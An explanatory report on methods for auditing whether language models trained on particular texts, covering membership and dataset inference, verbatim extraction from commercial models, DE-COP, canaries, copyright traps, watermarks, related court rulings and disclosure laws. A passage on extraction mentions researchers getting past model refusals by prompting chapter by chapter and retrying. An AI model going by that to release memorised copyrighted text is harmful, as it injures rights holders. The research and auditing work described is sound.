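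On GPT-3.5, the p-value was about 0.00006 for books presumed to be in the corpus and 0.71 for books presumed to be outside it, and the test cost roughly $156 per dataset. The books came from BookMIA, so an age difference between the two groups could explain some of the gap. The method also has the usual problem that the owner must supply an unused dataset that matches the suspect one.

An auditor with the weights can look for a dataset's influence inside the model. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers. It measures how strongly a model associates thousands of keywords with each label. For example, a model trained on one collection of emotional posts might link "exam" with fear. It then trains a reference model on the suspect dataset alone, starting from the same pretrained model, and correlates the reference model's associations with those of the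 audited model.

On classifiers of 14 million parameters, the method achieved an AUC of 0.98 for datasets about emotions and beat earlier methods by a wide margin on medical texts, which the researchers had divided by topic. It did slightly worse than the best earlier method on essays by learners of English, where the datasets shared fewer keywords. Because the method relies on associations rather than sentences, some of the signal might survive paraphrasing, but this experiment didn't test that. Relying on associations also creates false positives, as Gobeajă and colleagues acknowledge, because a dataset the developer never used can contain associations similar to those in the training data.

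### Reworded collections

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a reworded collection and then run dataset inference with the originals. Zhou and colleagues tested rephrasing by rewording the suspect model's answers, not its training data. The example with normal scores therefore shows only the arithmetic of pooling, not that a signal of 0.11 survives paraphrase.

If paraphrasing halved the gap, the AUC would fall from 0.53 to about 0.515, and the auditor would need four times as many texts for the same z, or 4,000 on each side instead of 1,000. The held-out set would also have to match about twice as closely, because a mismatch half as large would be enough to produce the same AUC.

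Tests on single texts suggest that the gap is above zero, at least after fine-tuning. Ertan et al. and Yin et al. both trained models on paraphrases and found a signal when they scored the originals. Pre-training may be different. *Hubble* (2025) built a set of models to study memorisation and inserted paraphrases of the MMLU exam questions into 100 billion tokens of their training data. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters answered the original questions no better than chance. There could still be a small change in loss that a pooled test would detect, but if paraphrasing removed the signal entirely, testing more texts would not help.

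The same models had learned facts from paraphrased biographies. Given only a person's name, a tester could recover personal details more accurately from the larger model than from models trained on the original biographies, although this depended on the question format and the model's size. An auditor might therefore do better to pool answers to questions about a collection's facts than to pool losses on its sentences. The held-out set would then need facts that are equally well known from other sources, which may be even harder to find than matching prose.

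## What can a model's own output prove?

A publisher who can't get token probabilities or find a comparable set of texts that weren't used in training can still collect what a model writes. Most of that output proves very little about training, but long passages that match the publisher's text word for word are probably the strongest evidence an outsider can get.

### Long verbatim passages

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text that it memorised in training. Suppose a model that never trained on a passage gave each correct token a probability of one in four, which is generous for fiction. Its chance of producing 50 particular tokens in a row would be 0.25⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and a million attempts would raise that only to about 1 in 10²⁴. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 words,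 as the accepted minimum for claiming extraction.

The calculation assumes that the text is hard to predict, unlike a standard legal clause, and that the prompt doesn't supply it. A model can also learn a famous sentence from any of the thousands of pages that quote it.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They found runs of words that appeared in the same order in a book and a model's output, and joined runs separated by only a few words. They counted only joined passages with at least 100 matching words. The table shows the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

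| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers had to get past refusals to extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from the other two models. Claude produced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the US. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even a small share can be strong evidence. For example, Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel from July 2025, after all four models' cutoff dates, and got nothing. One novel is a small control, but it matters more here that a 100-word match is unlikely to occur by chance.

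Extraction shows that the text was in the corpus, but not how it got there. A model that reproduces nearly all of a novel can't have learned it from reviews, but the text could have come from a pirate library, a scanned print copy or a fan's upload. Extracting a novel would refute a claim that the developer excluded its text, but not Anthropic's narrower claim that no released model trained on LibGen. Except for the four books that Claude reproduced almost whole, Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the extracted passages were in the corpus, since a 100-word passage could be a long quotation on somebody's website.

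### When extraction fails

GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they prompted it chapter by chapter and retried after refusals, so the first result reflected the model's safeguards as much as what it had memorized.

Models also don't memorise most of what they train on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book entirely. An auditor will therefore usually fail to extract an ordinary novel even if it was in the training data.

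Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four models, and got none of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, from any of them. The novel is in Books3, a pirated collection that has circulated as pre-training data since 2020, so one or more of the developers may well have trained on it. A failed extraction is even less informative when developers may have reworded their training data. A model trained only on a paraphrase of a chapter has little of the original wording to reproduce, so extraction would probably fail whether the developer excluded the chapter or reworded it.

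### Short matches

An auditor who can't extract long passages may count short ones instead. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) did this with 81 books and three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model on other books, gave it detailed summaries of excerpts from a test book, and collected 100 attempts to write out each excerpt. A word in the book counted as covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that also appeared in at least one attempt. For some books, coverage reached 85–90%.

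Cooper, who helped design Ahmed and colleagues' stricter measure, argues that these coverage figures are invalid. Five words are about seven tokens. If a model has a one-in-four chance of producing each token, it will produce a given run of seven about once in 16,000 tries. The 100 attempts per excerpt add up to roughly 100 times the length of the book, so some matches could occur by chance. The summaries can also supply the words that match. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a night trip to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* discounted overlaps of five consecutive words between summary and output, but this example has no such overlap, so the match would still count.

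For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20–51%, although no single attempt reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. The researchers did not run the procedure on books published after the models' cutoff dates, so the study doesn't show how much coverage arises without training on the book. When they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. That result doesn't measure the false positive rate, because the novel may have been in GPT-4o's original training data. Cooper accepts that the study's longest passages, up to about 460 words, are real extraction.

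Cooper concedes that short matches could together still be valid evidence if an auditor measured how many arise for texts the model can't have trained on.

### N-gram coverage

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, turn short matches into a membership test. The auditor gives the model the first half of a text and collects 50 or 100 continuations. Each one gets a score:

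coverage = words of the real ending that lie in a shared run of at least L words / all words of the real ending

Suppose the text is "The ferry left forty minutes late on Tuesday because a winch had jammed", the model receives everything through "Tuesday", and L is 3. The continuation "because a winch had failed" shares a run of four words with the real ending, so its coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. "After a stuck winch held it up" scores 0, though it gives the same explanation. The auditor usually keeps the highest score among the continuations and flags the text if that score passes a threshold.

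The test needs only generated text, and it improves as the auditor collects more continuations. It still checks for the original wording, so a model trained on a paraphrase could repeat every fact and score close to zero.

### Picking the original from its paraphrases

DE-COP is a multiple-choice test that Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, designed for models that return only text. It works as follows:

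1. Another language model writes three paraphrases of a passage.
2. The auditor shows the suspect model the original and the paraphrases as options A to D and asks which is the real text. Models tend to favour certain letters, so the auditor repeats the question in all 24 possible orders.
3. The auditor averages the share of correct answers over many passages from the book. Guessing would give 25%.
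4. The auditor compares this average with the average for books published after the model's cutoff date.

In the original tests, ChatGPT chose correctly 72% of the time on older, well-known books, and Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time. Ten human judges scored about 34% on a sample and did slightly better on the newer books. Duarte and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases of older books were not easier to spot, so the models must have trained on those books. But they acknowledge that the older books were mostly bestsellers, which people quote and discuss widely online. Claude's AUC also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. It was 0.95 when an earlier Claude model had written them and 0.88 when ChatGPT had.

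Some controlled evidence supports the premise that models favour wording from their training data. *Hubble* inserted one paraphrase from each of a set of pairs into a model's training data, and the models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted version after as few as four copies. But the same preference could make DE-COP fail if a developer had trained on a paraphrase, because the model would no longer favour the original.

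Hallinan and colleagues ran both tests on the same texts, and the table shows the AUCs. Tülu is a family of open models whose fine-tuning data is public.

| Members and non-members | Models | N-gram coverage | DE-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous books and books from 2023 onwards | Three GPT-3.5 versions | 0.84–0.91 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from after March 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.83–0.84 | 0.50–0.56 |
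| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.55–0.57 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Fine-tuning data and similar data left out | Tülu | 0.72–0.85 | 0.43–0.52 |

The drop in n-gram coverage from 0.84 to 0.57 on GPT-4 suggests that much of the method's success on Wikipedia came from differences between old and new articles. The comparison of versions may be too harsh, though, because a new version can keep sentences from the old one, and the model may therefore have trained on part of the "unused" text. DE-COP did no better than guessing on either Wikipedia comparison or on the fine-tuning data. Hallinan and colleagues suspect that weaker models can't handle the multiple-choice format, which may explain Tülu's results but probably not GPT-4's.

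### The paywalled O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used DE-COP to test whether OpenAI's models had trained on paywalled text. They used 13,962 paragraphs from 34 O'Reilly Media technical books. The publisher offers the first 1,500 characters of each chapter, and all of chapters one and four, as free previews, and reserves the rest for paying readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases for the test.

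The GPT-4o test compared 19 books from 2020 to 2022 with five from 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. On the paywalled text the AUC was 0.82, meaning the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of one older and one newer book. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.60 to 0.96. On the free previews the AUC was 0.64. GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had AUCs of 0.56 and 0.54 on the paywalled text, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

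GPT-4o also picked the original 78% of the time for books published after its training cutoff. Most of its success therefore came from telling human prose from Claude's, and only its extra accuracy on older books is evidence that it was trained on them. As models get better at telling the two kinds of prose apart, there is less room for a gap in accuracy between older and newer books.

The main weakness is that the study had only five newer books. Rosenblat and colleagues found that two of them had been partly available before the cutoff, because O'Reilly publishes draft chapters early. One of these, *Building Green Software*, scored as high as the older books. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have trained on the drafts, in which case their estimate is too low. Dropping that book raised the AUC for all paragraphs, free and paywalled, from 0.79 to 0.86. But its sentences might instead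 be easy to tell from paraphrases, in which case DE-COP would have given a high score to a book the model never trained on. The other three newer books are too few to decide between these explanations.

Two other checks support the result. When the researchers randomly relabelled the books as old or new 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the relabellings gave an AUC as high as 0.82. The result also held when other models wrote the paraphrases. On a smaller sample of all paragraphs, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 with Claude's paraphrases and higher with those of two other models. The difference between paywalled and free text was much less stable. When the researchers compared the last free passage of each chapter with the first paywalled one, the free text had the higher AUC, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

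All of the books were in LibGen, and O'Reilly Media had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that GPT-4o could also have learned some of the text from quotations on the web or from passages that users pasted into ChatGPT. Co-author Tim O'Reilly is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation partly funded the study. The researchers call their findings preliminary. The findings are a good reason to ask OpenAI about its records, but they are too weak to show that it trained on any particular book.

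### Retelling a plot

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured copying that keeps a story's content but not its words. They took human-written summaries from CliffsNotes study guides to 118 copyrighted novels and had GPT-4 list about twenty key events from each. They then gave the model under test the opening of a story based on one of the events and told it to write an original story. Another model checked which of the listed events appeared in that story, and a simple search counted the novel's characters, excluding names already in the prompt. The test recorded copying when a story passed a threshold of five events or three characters.

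To test for literal copying, the researchers gave each model 200 words from one of 16 books and compared its output with the book's next 50 words. They scored similarity by the longest sequence of words that the two texts shared in the same order, with gaps allowed, and counted scores above 0.8 as copying. The rates below are for models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Literal copying | Events copied | Characters copied |
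|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

In both Llama families, the 70B model copied more than the smaller models on every copying measure. A method that stops a model from completing long runs of copied words cut Llama 3 70B's literal copying to 0.6%, but its event copying rose slightly to 7.2%. Filters that hide extraction from an auditor may therefore leave event copying visible. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count as extraction, yet its output followed the prologue's scene with Ser Waymar and the Others. They looked at only a few examples and did not measure how common this was.

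But event copying isn't evidence that a model trained on the novel. Chen and colleagues took their events from study guides, so a model trained on the guides but not the novels could reproduce every event on the list. They also didn't test novels from after the models' cutoff dates, so their rates include some overlap by chance. When people checked the results, only 68% of the events the software had flagged were in the stories.

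The same objection applies to anyone who asks a chatbot to retell a book. Reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan sites describe the plots of famous novels in detail, much as they would teach a model the name Harry Potter. How much a correct retelling should change an auditor's mind depends on how likely it would be without the book:

odds after = odds before × P(retells | trained on the book) / P(retells | not trained on it)

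Suppose a model would correctly retell a famous novel 95% of the time if it had trained on the book and 90% of the time if it had trained only on pages about it. A correct retelling should then raise an auditor's estimate of the probability that the model trained on the book from 50% to about 51%. For an obscure novel, the two figures might be 30% and 1%, and a correct retelling would raise the estimate from 50% to about 97%. But a model is least likely to retell obscure novels. The auditor also has to turn off web search, because a chatbot that can fetch pages can summarise a novel it never trained on.

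Better questions concern details that reviews leave out. *CopyBench* includes 589 questions that GPT-4 wrote from passages in the books themselves. Llama 3 8B scored 18.6 and Llama 3 70B scored 40.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely their answers matched the expected ones. The biographies in *Hubble* suggest that questions like these might work even for a reworded book, but a fair test would need comparable questions about books the model can't have trained on.

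### What courts have done with model output

Courts have mostly considered output to decide whether it infringes copyright, not whether it proves training. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when experts tried to extract them, and treated that as too little to matter. A 50-word match can be long enough to show memorisation, but the plaintiffs didn't need output to prove training because Meta did not dispute that it had trained on their books. The same was true in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week. Both rulings found that training can be fair use, with limits, and both noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' works, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

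In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, the same inference researchers draw when they extract training text from a model. It found that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed.

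Copyright also covers some copying that isn't word for word. Chen and colleagues quote the 1930 US ruling in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* that the right "cannot be limited literally to the text". In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein applied this idea to ChatGPT in the authors' suit against OpenAI. He compared *A Game of Thrones* with ChatGPT's detailed summary of it, and held that a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar. The ruling only let the claim go forward. For an auditor, the same summary is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the novel, because so many other summaries of the novel exist.

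*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes, in its discussion of EU law, that most tests of memorisation still measure literal overlap and struggle with parallels in structure or style. Courts will therefore depend heavily on expert witnesses. Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in litigation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which generated text is valid evidence of extraction, partly to help judges assess expert testimony. A judge could start by asking whether the expert ran the same procedure on a book that the model can't have trained on, and how much of that book the procedure appeared to recover.

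## Can owners mark their text so that training on it can be proved later?

Extraction works only when a model has memorised a long passage, which is rare for an ordinary book. Membership tests can detect fainter traces, but nobody can measure how often they would flag a text that the developer never used. An owner can make that error rate measurable by putting something random into the text before publishing it.

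### A random number in an article

Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article it posts, with all billion possibilities equally likely. A model that never trained on an article has no information about which identifier the publisher drew for it. The model may assign higher probability to some numbers, such as 123-456-789, but the publisher is unlikely to have drawn one of them.

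Zhang and colleagues, who argued that ordinary membership inference can't prove training, use this idea to get a test with a known error rate. The auditor ranks all N possible strings by the model's loss, lowest first, and flags the model if the published string is among the first k. For any given model, at most k strings can be among the first k. A string drawn at random, without regard to the model, is therefore one of them with a probability of at most k/N:

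false positive rate ≤ k / N

If the article's identifier ranks in the top 1,000 of a billion possible identifiers, the false positive rate is at most one in a million. The auditor doesn't need the corpus or any retraining, because the test relies only on the publisher having chosen the identifier at random. Scoring a billion strings would be slow, so the auditor can instead compare the published identifier with a random sample. If it scores higher than 9,999 others, the p-value is 1 in 10,000.

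The bound holds only if the publisher drew the string uniformly at random before seeing the model. An editor who makes up a random-looking number hasn't drawn it uniformly. A publisher that had already seen the model could keep trying numbers until it found one that the model happened to predict well. A court would presumably want a dated record of the draw, perhaps deposited with a third party.

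The string also must not influence anything else in the corpus. The name Harry Potter would fail as a mark even if Rowling had drawn it from a list, because thousands of other pages repeat it. Hardly anyone will quote a meaningless code hidden in a page's HTML, but other sites do copy whole pages, so the developer may have trained on one of those copies instead of the original.

The k/N bound applies to a single test. If a publisher checks 10,000 articles, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, it has up to a 1% chance of making at least one. The bound also doesn't measure how often the test will catch a developer that did use the article. A model is unlikely to remember a nine-digit number that appeared once among trillions of tokens.

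### Canaries and copyright traps

A canary is a random string planted for later testing. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested two kinds of mark that an owner repeats across many documents: random character sequences, and ordinary letters swapped for Unicode characters that look the same. Detection depended on the mark's length and how often it was repeated. More unmarked training data weakened the signal, but it stayed strong if the model grew too.

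Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, measured how often a marked passage must be repeated before its use in training a fairly small model can be detected. A copyright trap is a made-up passage inserted into a text, named after the invented streets that mapmakers used to catch copyists. The researchers put a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books. The traps were 25 to 100 tokens long and repeated up to 1,000 times. A partner team then trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens that included these books.

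Traps repeated 100 times were undetectable. Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748, which rose from about 0.65 for text that a reference model predicted easily to 0.8 for text it predicted poorly. These repetitions added 100,000 tokens to books that averaged about 98,000, roughly doubling their length. An owner might be able to hide that much text in a website's code or spread it over a newspaper's archive, but could not hide it in a printed novel.

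A developer that removes repeated passages would also remove most of the copies. Shilov and colleagues designed altered copies as traps of this kind and found in fine-tuning experiments that a model can still learn a passage from versions in which some tokens differ.

An owner can also plant a false fact. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, wrote plausible passages about an invented entity and its attributes, because a filter is less likely to remove fluent prose than random characters. The owner can then check for the watermark by asking the model about the entity.

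An invented fact is the planted mark most likely to survive a paraphrase, since it is part of the text's meaning. The *Hubble* models, for example, learned personal details from reworded biographies. The rank test could apply here too. If a publisher picks an invented captain's name at random from 500 equally plausible ones, a model that never trained on the text has at most a 1 in 500 chance of ranking that name first. However, the publisher has to print something false, which readers may repeat elsewhere.

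### Random strings that are already in the text

Some published text already contains random strings, such as cryptographic hashes (fixed-length codes that software computes from a file), shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use these strings for audits in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. The format of each type is public, so an auditor can generate as many new ones as needed. The new strings serve as the matching data not used in training, which dataset inference usually lacks.

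For each identifier in the suspect dataset, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 look-alikes, scored all 128 with several membership tests, and ranked them. If the developer didn't use the dataset, the real identifier is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 128. They then checked whether the ranks of the 100 identifiers in each dataset were spread evenly.

The researchers tried this on Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, all with known training data. Every dataset the developers had used gave a p-value of 0.0031 or less, and the unused ones gave values between 0.066 and 0.96. Pooling accounted for most of this difference, because loss alone separated real identifiers from look-alikes in Pythia-12B's training data with an AUC of only 0.59.

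The look-alikes must have exactly the same format as the originals. When the researchers deliberately generated them in slightly wrong formats, the test produced false positives. Even a difference in capitalization is enough to cause this.

A widely copied identifier is weak evidence that a model trained on a particular dataset. The hash of a popular program may appear on hundreds of download pages, and the model could have memorized it from any of them. Wei and colleagues could reliably detect hashes in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, only if they had occurred at least 90 times in its training data, and a hash that common is unlikely to identify a single owner. Auditors should probably prefer identifiers that a web search finds nowhere else.

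Most prose contains no hashes. For school maths problems, Rossi and colleagues instead changed the numbers in each problem and worked out the new answers. After they fine-tuned a small model on 100 such problems, the test gave a p-value of about 0.000002. The test is sound when the published numbers were drawn at random. People who write problems by hand tend to prefer round numbers, so the real problem could stand out from its variants even if the model never trained on it.

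### Rewriting a text with a secret key

The remaining methods put the mark into the wording, so that readers see only ordinary prose. In the best-known scheme, a language model rewrites the text while software steers its choice of words. Before each token, the software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. After "The ferry left forty minutes", for example, "late" might be red and "behind" green, so the model would be more likely to write "behind schedule".

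Anyone with the key can recreate the green lists and count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance in about one of every 90,000 such texts.

A model trained on such text becomes slightly more likely to use the same green words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named this effect radioactivity. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports p-values below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. The key serves the same purpose as the random identifier, since a model that never trained on the text should be no more likely to favor one key's green words than another's.

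Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, compare keys directly:

1. A language model rewrites each document several times, with a different key each time.
2. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.
3. Later, the auditor measures the suspect model's perplexity on every version. For each document, d is the perplexity of the public version minus the average perplexity of the private ones.
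4. A t-test checks whether d is below zero on average: t = mean(d) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of documents.

With 900 documents, a mean difference of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2 give a t of −3 and a p-value of about 0.001. The same rewriting model produces all the versions, so the test does not compare human prose with machine prose.

Rewriting text to mark it can lower its quality. Rastogi and colleagues showed 40 rewritten abstracts to the papers' authors, who rated 28 acceptable or better and said 11 needed minor edits and one needed major edits. Novelists would probably be less willing to accept such changes.

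SPECTRA doesn't need control over the rewriting model's word choices. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, had a model write ten ordinary paraphrases of each document. A separate scoring model, which had never trained on the documents, gave each paraphrase a Min-K%++ score. The method then picks one at random, strongly favouring those whose score is close to the original's, so that the published version doesn't look like training data from the start. The auditor later computes

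ratio = score of the published paraphrase / score of the unpublished original

for both the suspect and the scoring model. The scores are negative and move towards zero with training. If both texts score −2.0 under the scoring model, the ratio is 1. If training on the paraphrase moves its score to −1.6 in the suspect model, the ratio falls to 0.8. A paired t-test checks whether the ratios are lower in the suspect model.

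STAMP and SPECTRA both need token probabilities, but TRACE, which *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes for fine-tuning data, needs only generated text. The owner rewrites the dataset with SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark. Its key gives each candidate word a series of zeros and ones, and words with more ones are more likely to be chosen. The owner then asks the suspect model questions from the dataset. A detector keeps only the tokens where the next word was hardest to predict, because the watermark has the most influence there, and checks whether the average of their zeros and ones exceeds one half.

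*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) uses pairs of words as the secret key. The method draws 250 pairs at random from the dataset's fairly common words, and a language model makes small edits so that the two words of each pair appear in the same question more often. The auditor has the suspect model write 20,000 questions, then counts how many of the secret pairs occur together unusually often. If 2% of all possible pairs do so, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs would pass by chance, and 15 or more would pass in roughly one of every 5,000 draws of the key.

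### How far to trust the p-values

The next table gives the main results. The STAMP and SPECTRA figures come from continued pre-training of existing models, and the others from fine-tuning.

| Method | Training in the test | p-values when the text was used | p-values when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 6.7 billion tokens, four benchmarks appearing once | 0.000007 to 0.0007 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
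| SPECTRA | 5 billion tokens, four small datasets | 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻¹² | 0.003 to 0.59 |
| TRACE | Three epochs on four question-and-answer datasets | 10⁻¹⁷² to 0.05 | 0.10 to 1.00 |
| Word pairs | Three epochs on three benchmarks | 10⁻⁹ to 0.008 (medians) | Error rate close to or below the nominal level over 1,000 random keys |

STAMP's result is impressive because each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the training tokens, and tests on single documents did no better than guessing. The same documents rewritten without a watermark also gave significant results, but much weaker ones. However, Huang and colleagues tried many random keys on unmarked models and found that STAMP's false positive rate can exceed its nominal level. This is probably because the t-test treats documents as independent, although they share one public key whose green words may happen to suit the model.

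An owner could avoid this by choosing at random, separately for each document, which version to publish. The owner could then pool the rank test over a collection. With four versions kept private, the public version would have the lowest perplexity one time in five if the model did not train on the document. Among 500 such documents, this would happen for about 100, and the probability of it happening for 130 or more by chance is less than 1 in 1,000.

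SPECTRA's p-values are tiny, but they don't have the rank test's guarantee. At the usual threshold of 0.05, SPECTRA would have wrongly flagged three of the four unused datasets, so Shetty and colleagues used 0.0001. The test assumes that two different models would give the same average ratio without training, which may not be true. If the models do differ, a larger collection would make the difference look more significant. For the unused case, they tested the original model, which hadn't been trained on the extra 5 billion tokens. A copy trained on those tokens without the marked text would have been a better control. The paper reports that each dataset is under 0.001% of the corpus, but its token counts give 0.001% to 0.003%.

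TRACE's extreme p-values shouldn't be taken literally either. Six of 12 tests on models that had not trained on the marked data gave p-values of 0.98 or higher, which a well-calibrated test would give about one time in fifty. The scores evidently vary more than the formula allows, and with another key they could be too high instead of too low. An auditor can check this by running the test with many decoy keys. Still, the signal was strong in most cases, and it remained highly significant after further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples.

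The error rate of Huang and colleagues' test is exact for any model because it depends only on the random draw of the word pairs. The test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 0.05 level, compared with 36 for TRACE in the same experiment. Diluting the marked text with other text weakened the mark. When marked text made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, all four models still showed the mark, but at 0.7% only the two larger ones did. The experiments did not cover pre-training, where a publisher's share of the corpus would usually be far smaller.

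### What survives rewording

Canaries mostly don't survive paraphrasing and data cleaning. A string of random characters adds nothing to a text's meaning, so a paraphrasing model will usually drop it, and ordinary cleaning removes hidden page code before training. Rossi and colleagues point out that crawlers can also learn to skip such strings. A natural identifier may survive slightly more often when the text depends on it. For example, the hash in a software bug report is only useful if the rewriter copies it exactly.

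Watermarks in the wording can survive light editing. Huang and colleagues deleted words, substituted synonyms or inserted emoji at rates of 20% or 30% before fine-tuning, which left most of each original sentence in place. Their word-pair mark gave average p-values of 0.03 or less in all nine tests, while STAMP's average rose above 0.05 in four.

A full paraphrase should do much more damage to a green-list watermark. A green word counts only if the words that determined its list also survive. If a rewriter keeps each word with probability 0.7 and the list depends on one preceding word, about 49% of the marked positions remain intact. If the list depends on three preceding words, only 24% do.

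The mark is easier to find when a developer trains on the watermarked text without altering it. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies can use watermarks to detect distillation, and that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. The paper's test ranks the true key among 999 decoys, using only text from the suspect model. For each key, it compares how that text and text watermarked with the key would change a small probe model during training. In experiments with open models trained on unaltered watermarked text, the test detected 80–92% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, depending on the watermark's settings.

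Watermarked text also has to make up much of the training data. In the same study, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the fine-tuning examples carried the mark. A publisher would rarely supply more than 10% of a developer's data.

The main STAMP, SPECTRA and TRACE experiments also trained on the marked version word for word, so they don't show how well those marks survive a full paraphrase. Huang and colleagues say their method isn't meant to withstand adversarial rewriting, and cite earlier work showing that no watermark can offer strong guarantees against arbitrary rewriting. So a missing mark is weak evidence that a developer left the text out. In November, *Logit Laundering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider that controls its model's outputs can also weaken the signal.

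### Text published without a mark

Owners have to add these marks before publication. If a novel came out unmarked in 2015, its author can mark a new edition, but that would only help with models that train on that edition. For the original text, the author has to rely on the methods for unmarked text. Natural identifiers are the exception. They are most common in code repositories and technical forums, so a software company may be able to test whether a model trained on code it published years ago.

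## What can outsiders check when developers disclose or open their data?

Outsiders have to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour, but the developer has the training files. Governments have started to require developers to describe those files, and courts sometimes let the opposing party's experts search them. Researchers have worked out ways to prove that a particular set of files produced a particular model. Access to the files settles most questions about verbatim reuse, but reworded text can still be hard to trace.

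### What the disclosure laws require

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

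Two of the topics bear on rewriting. The developer must say whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose, and whether it used synthetic data. A developer that had a model turn a million books into question-and-answer pairs could truthfully report that it processed its data to improve quality and that it used synthetic data.

California's training data transparency law sets no penalty. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible route to enforcement. Under the Unfair Competition Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. An author would struggle to show that a vague summary had caused such a loss.

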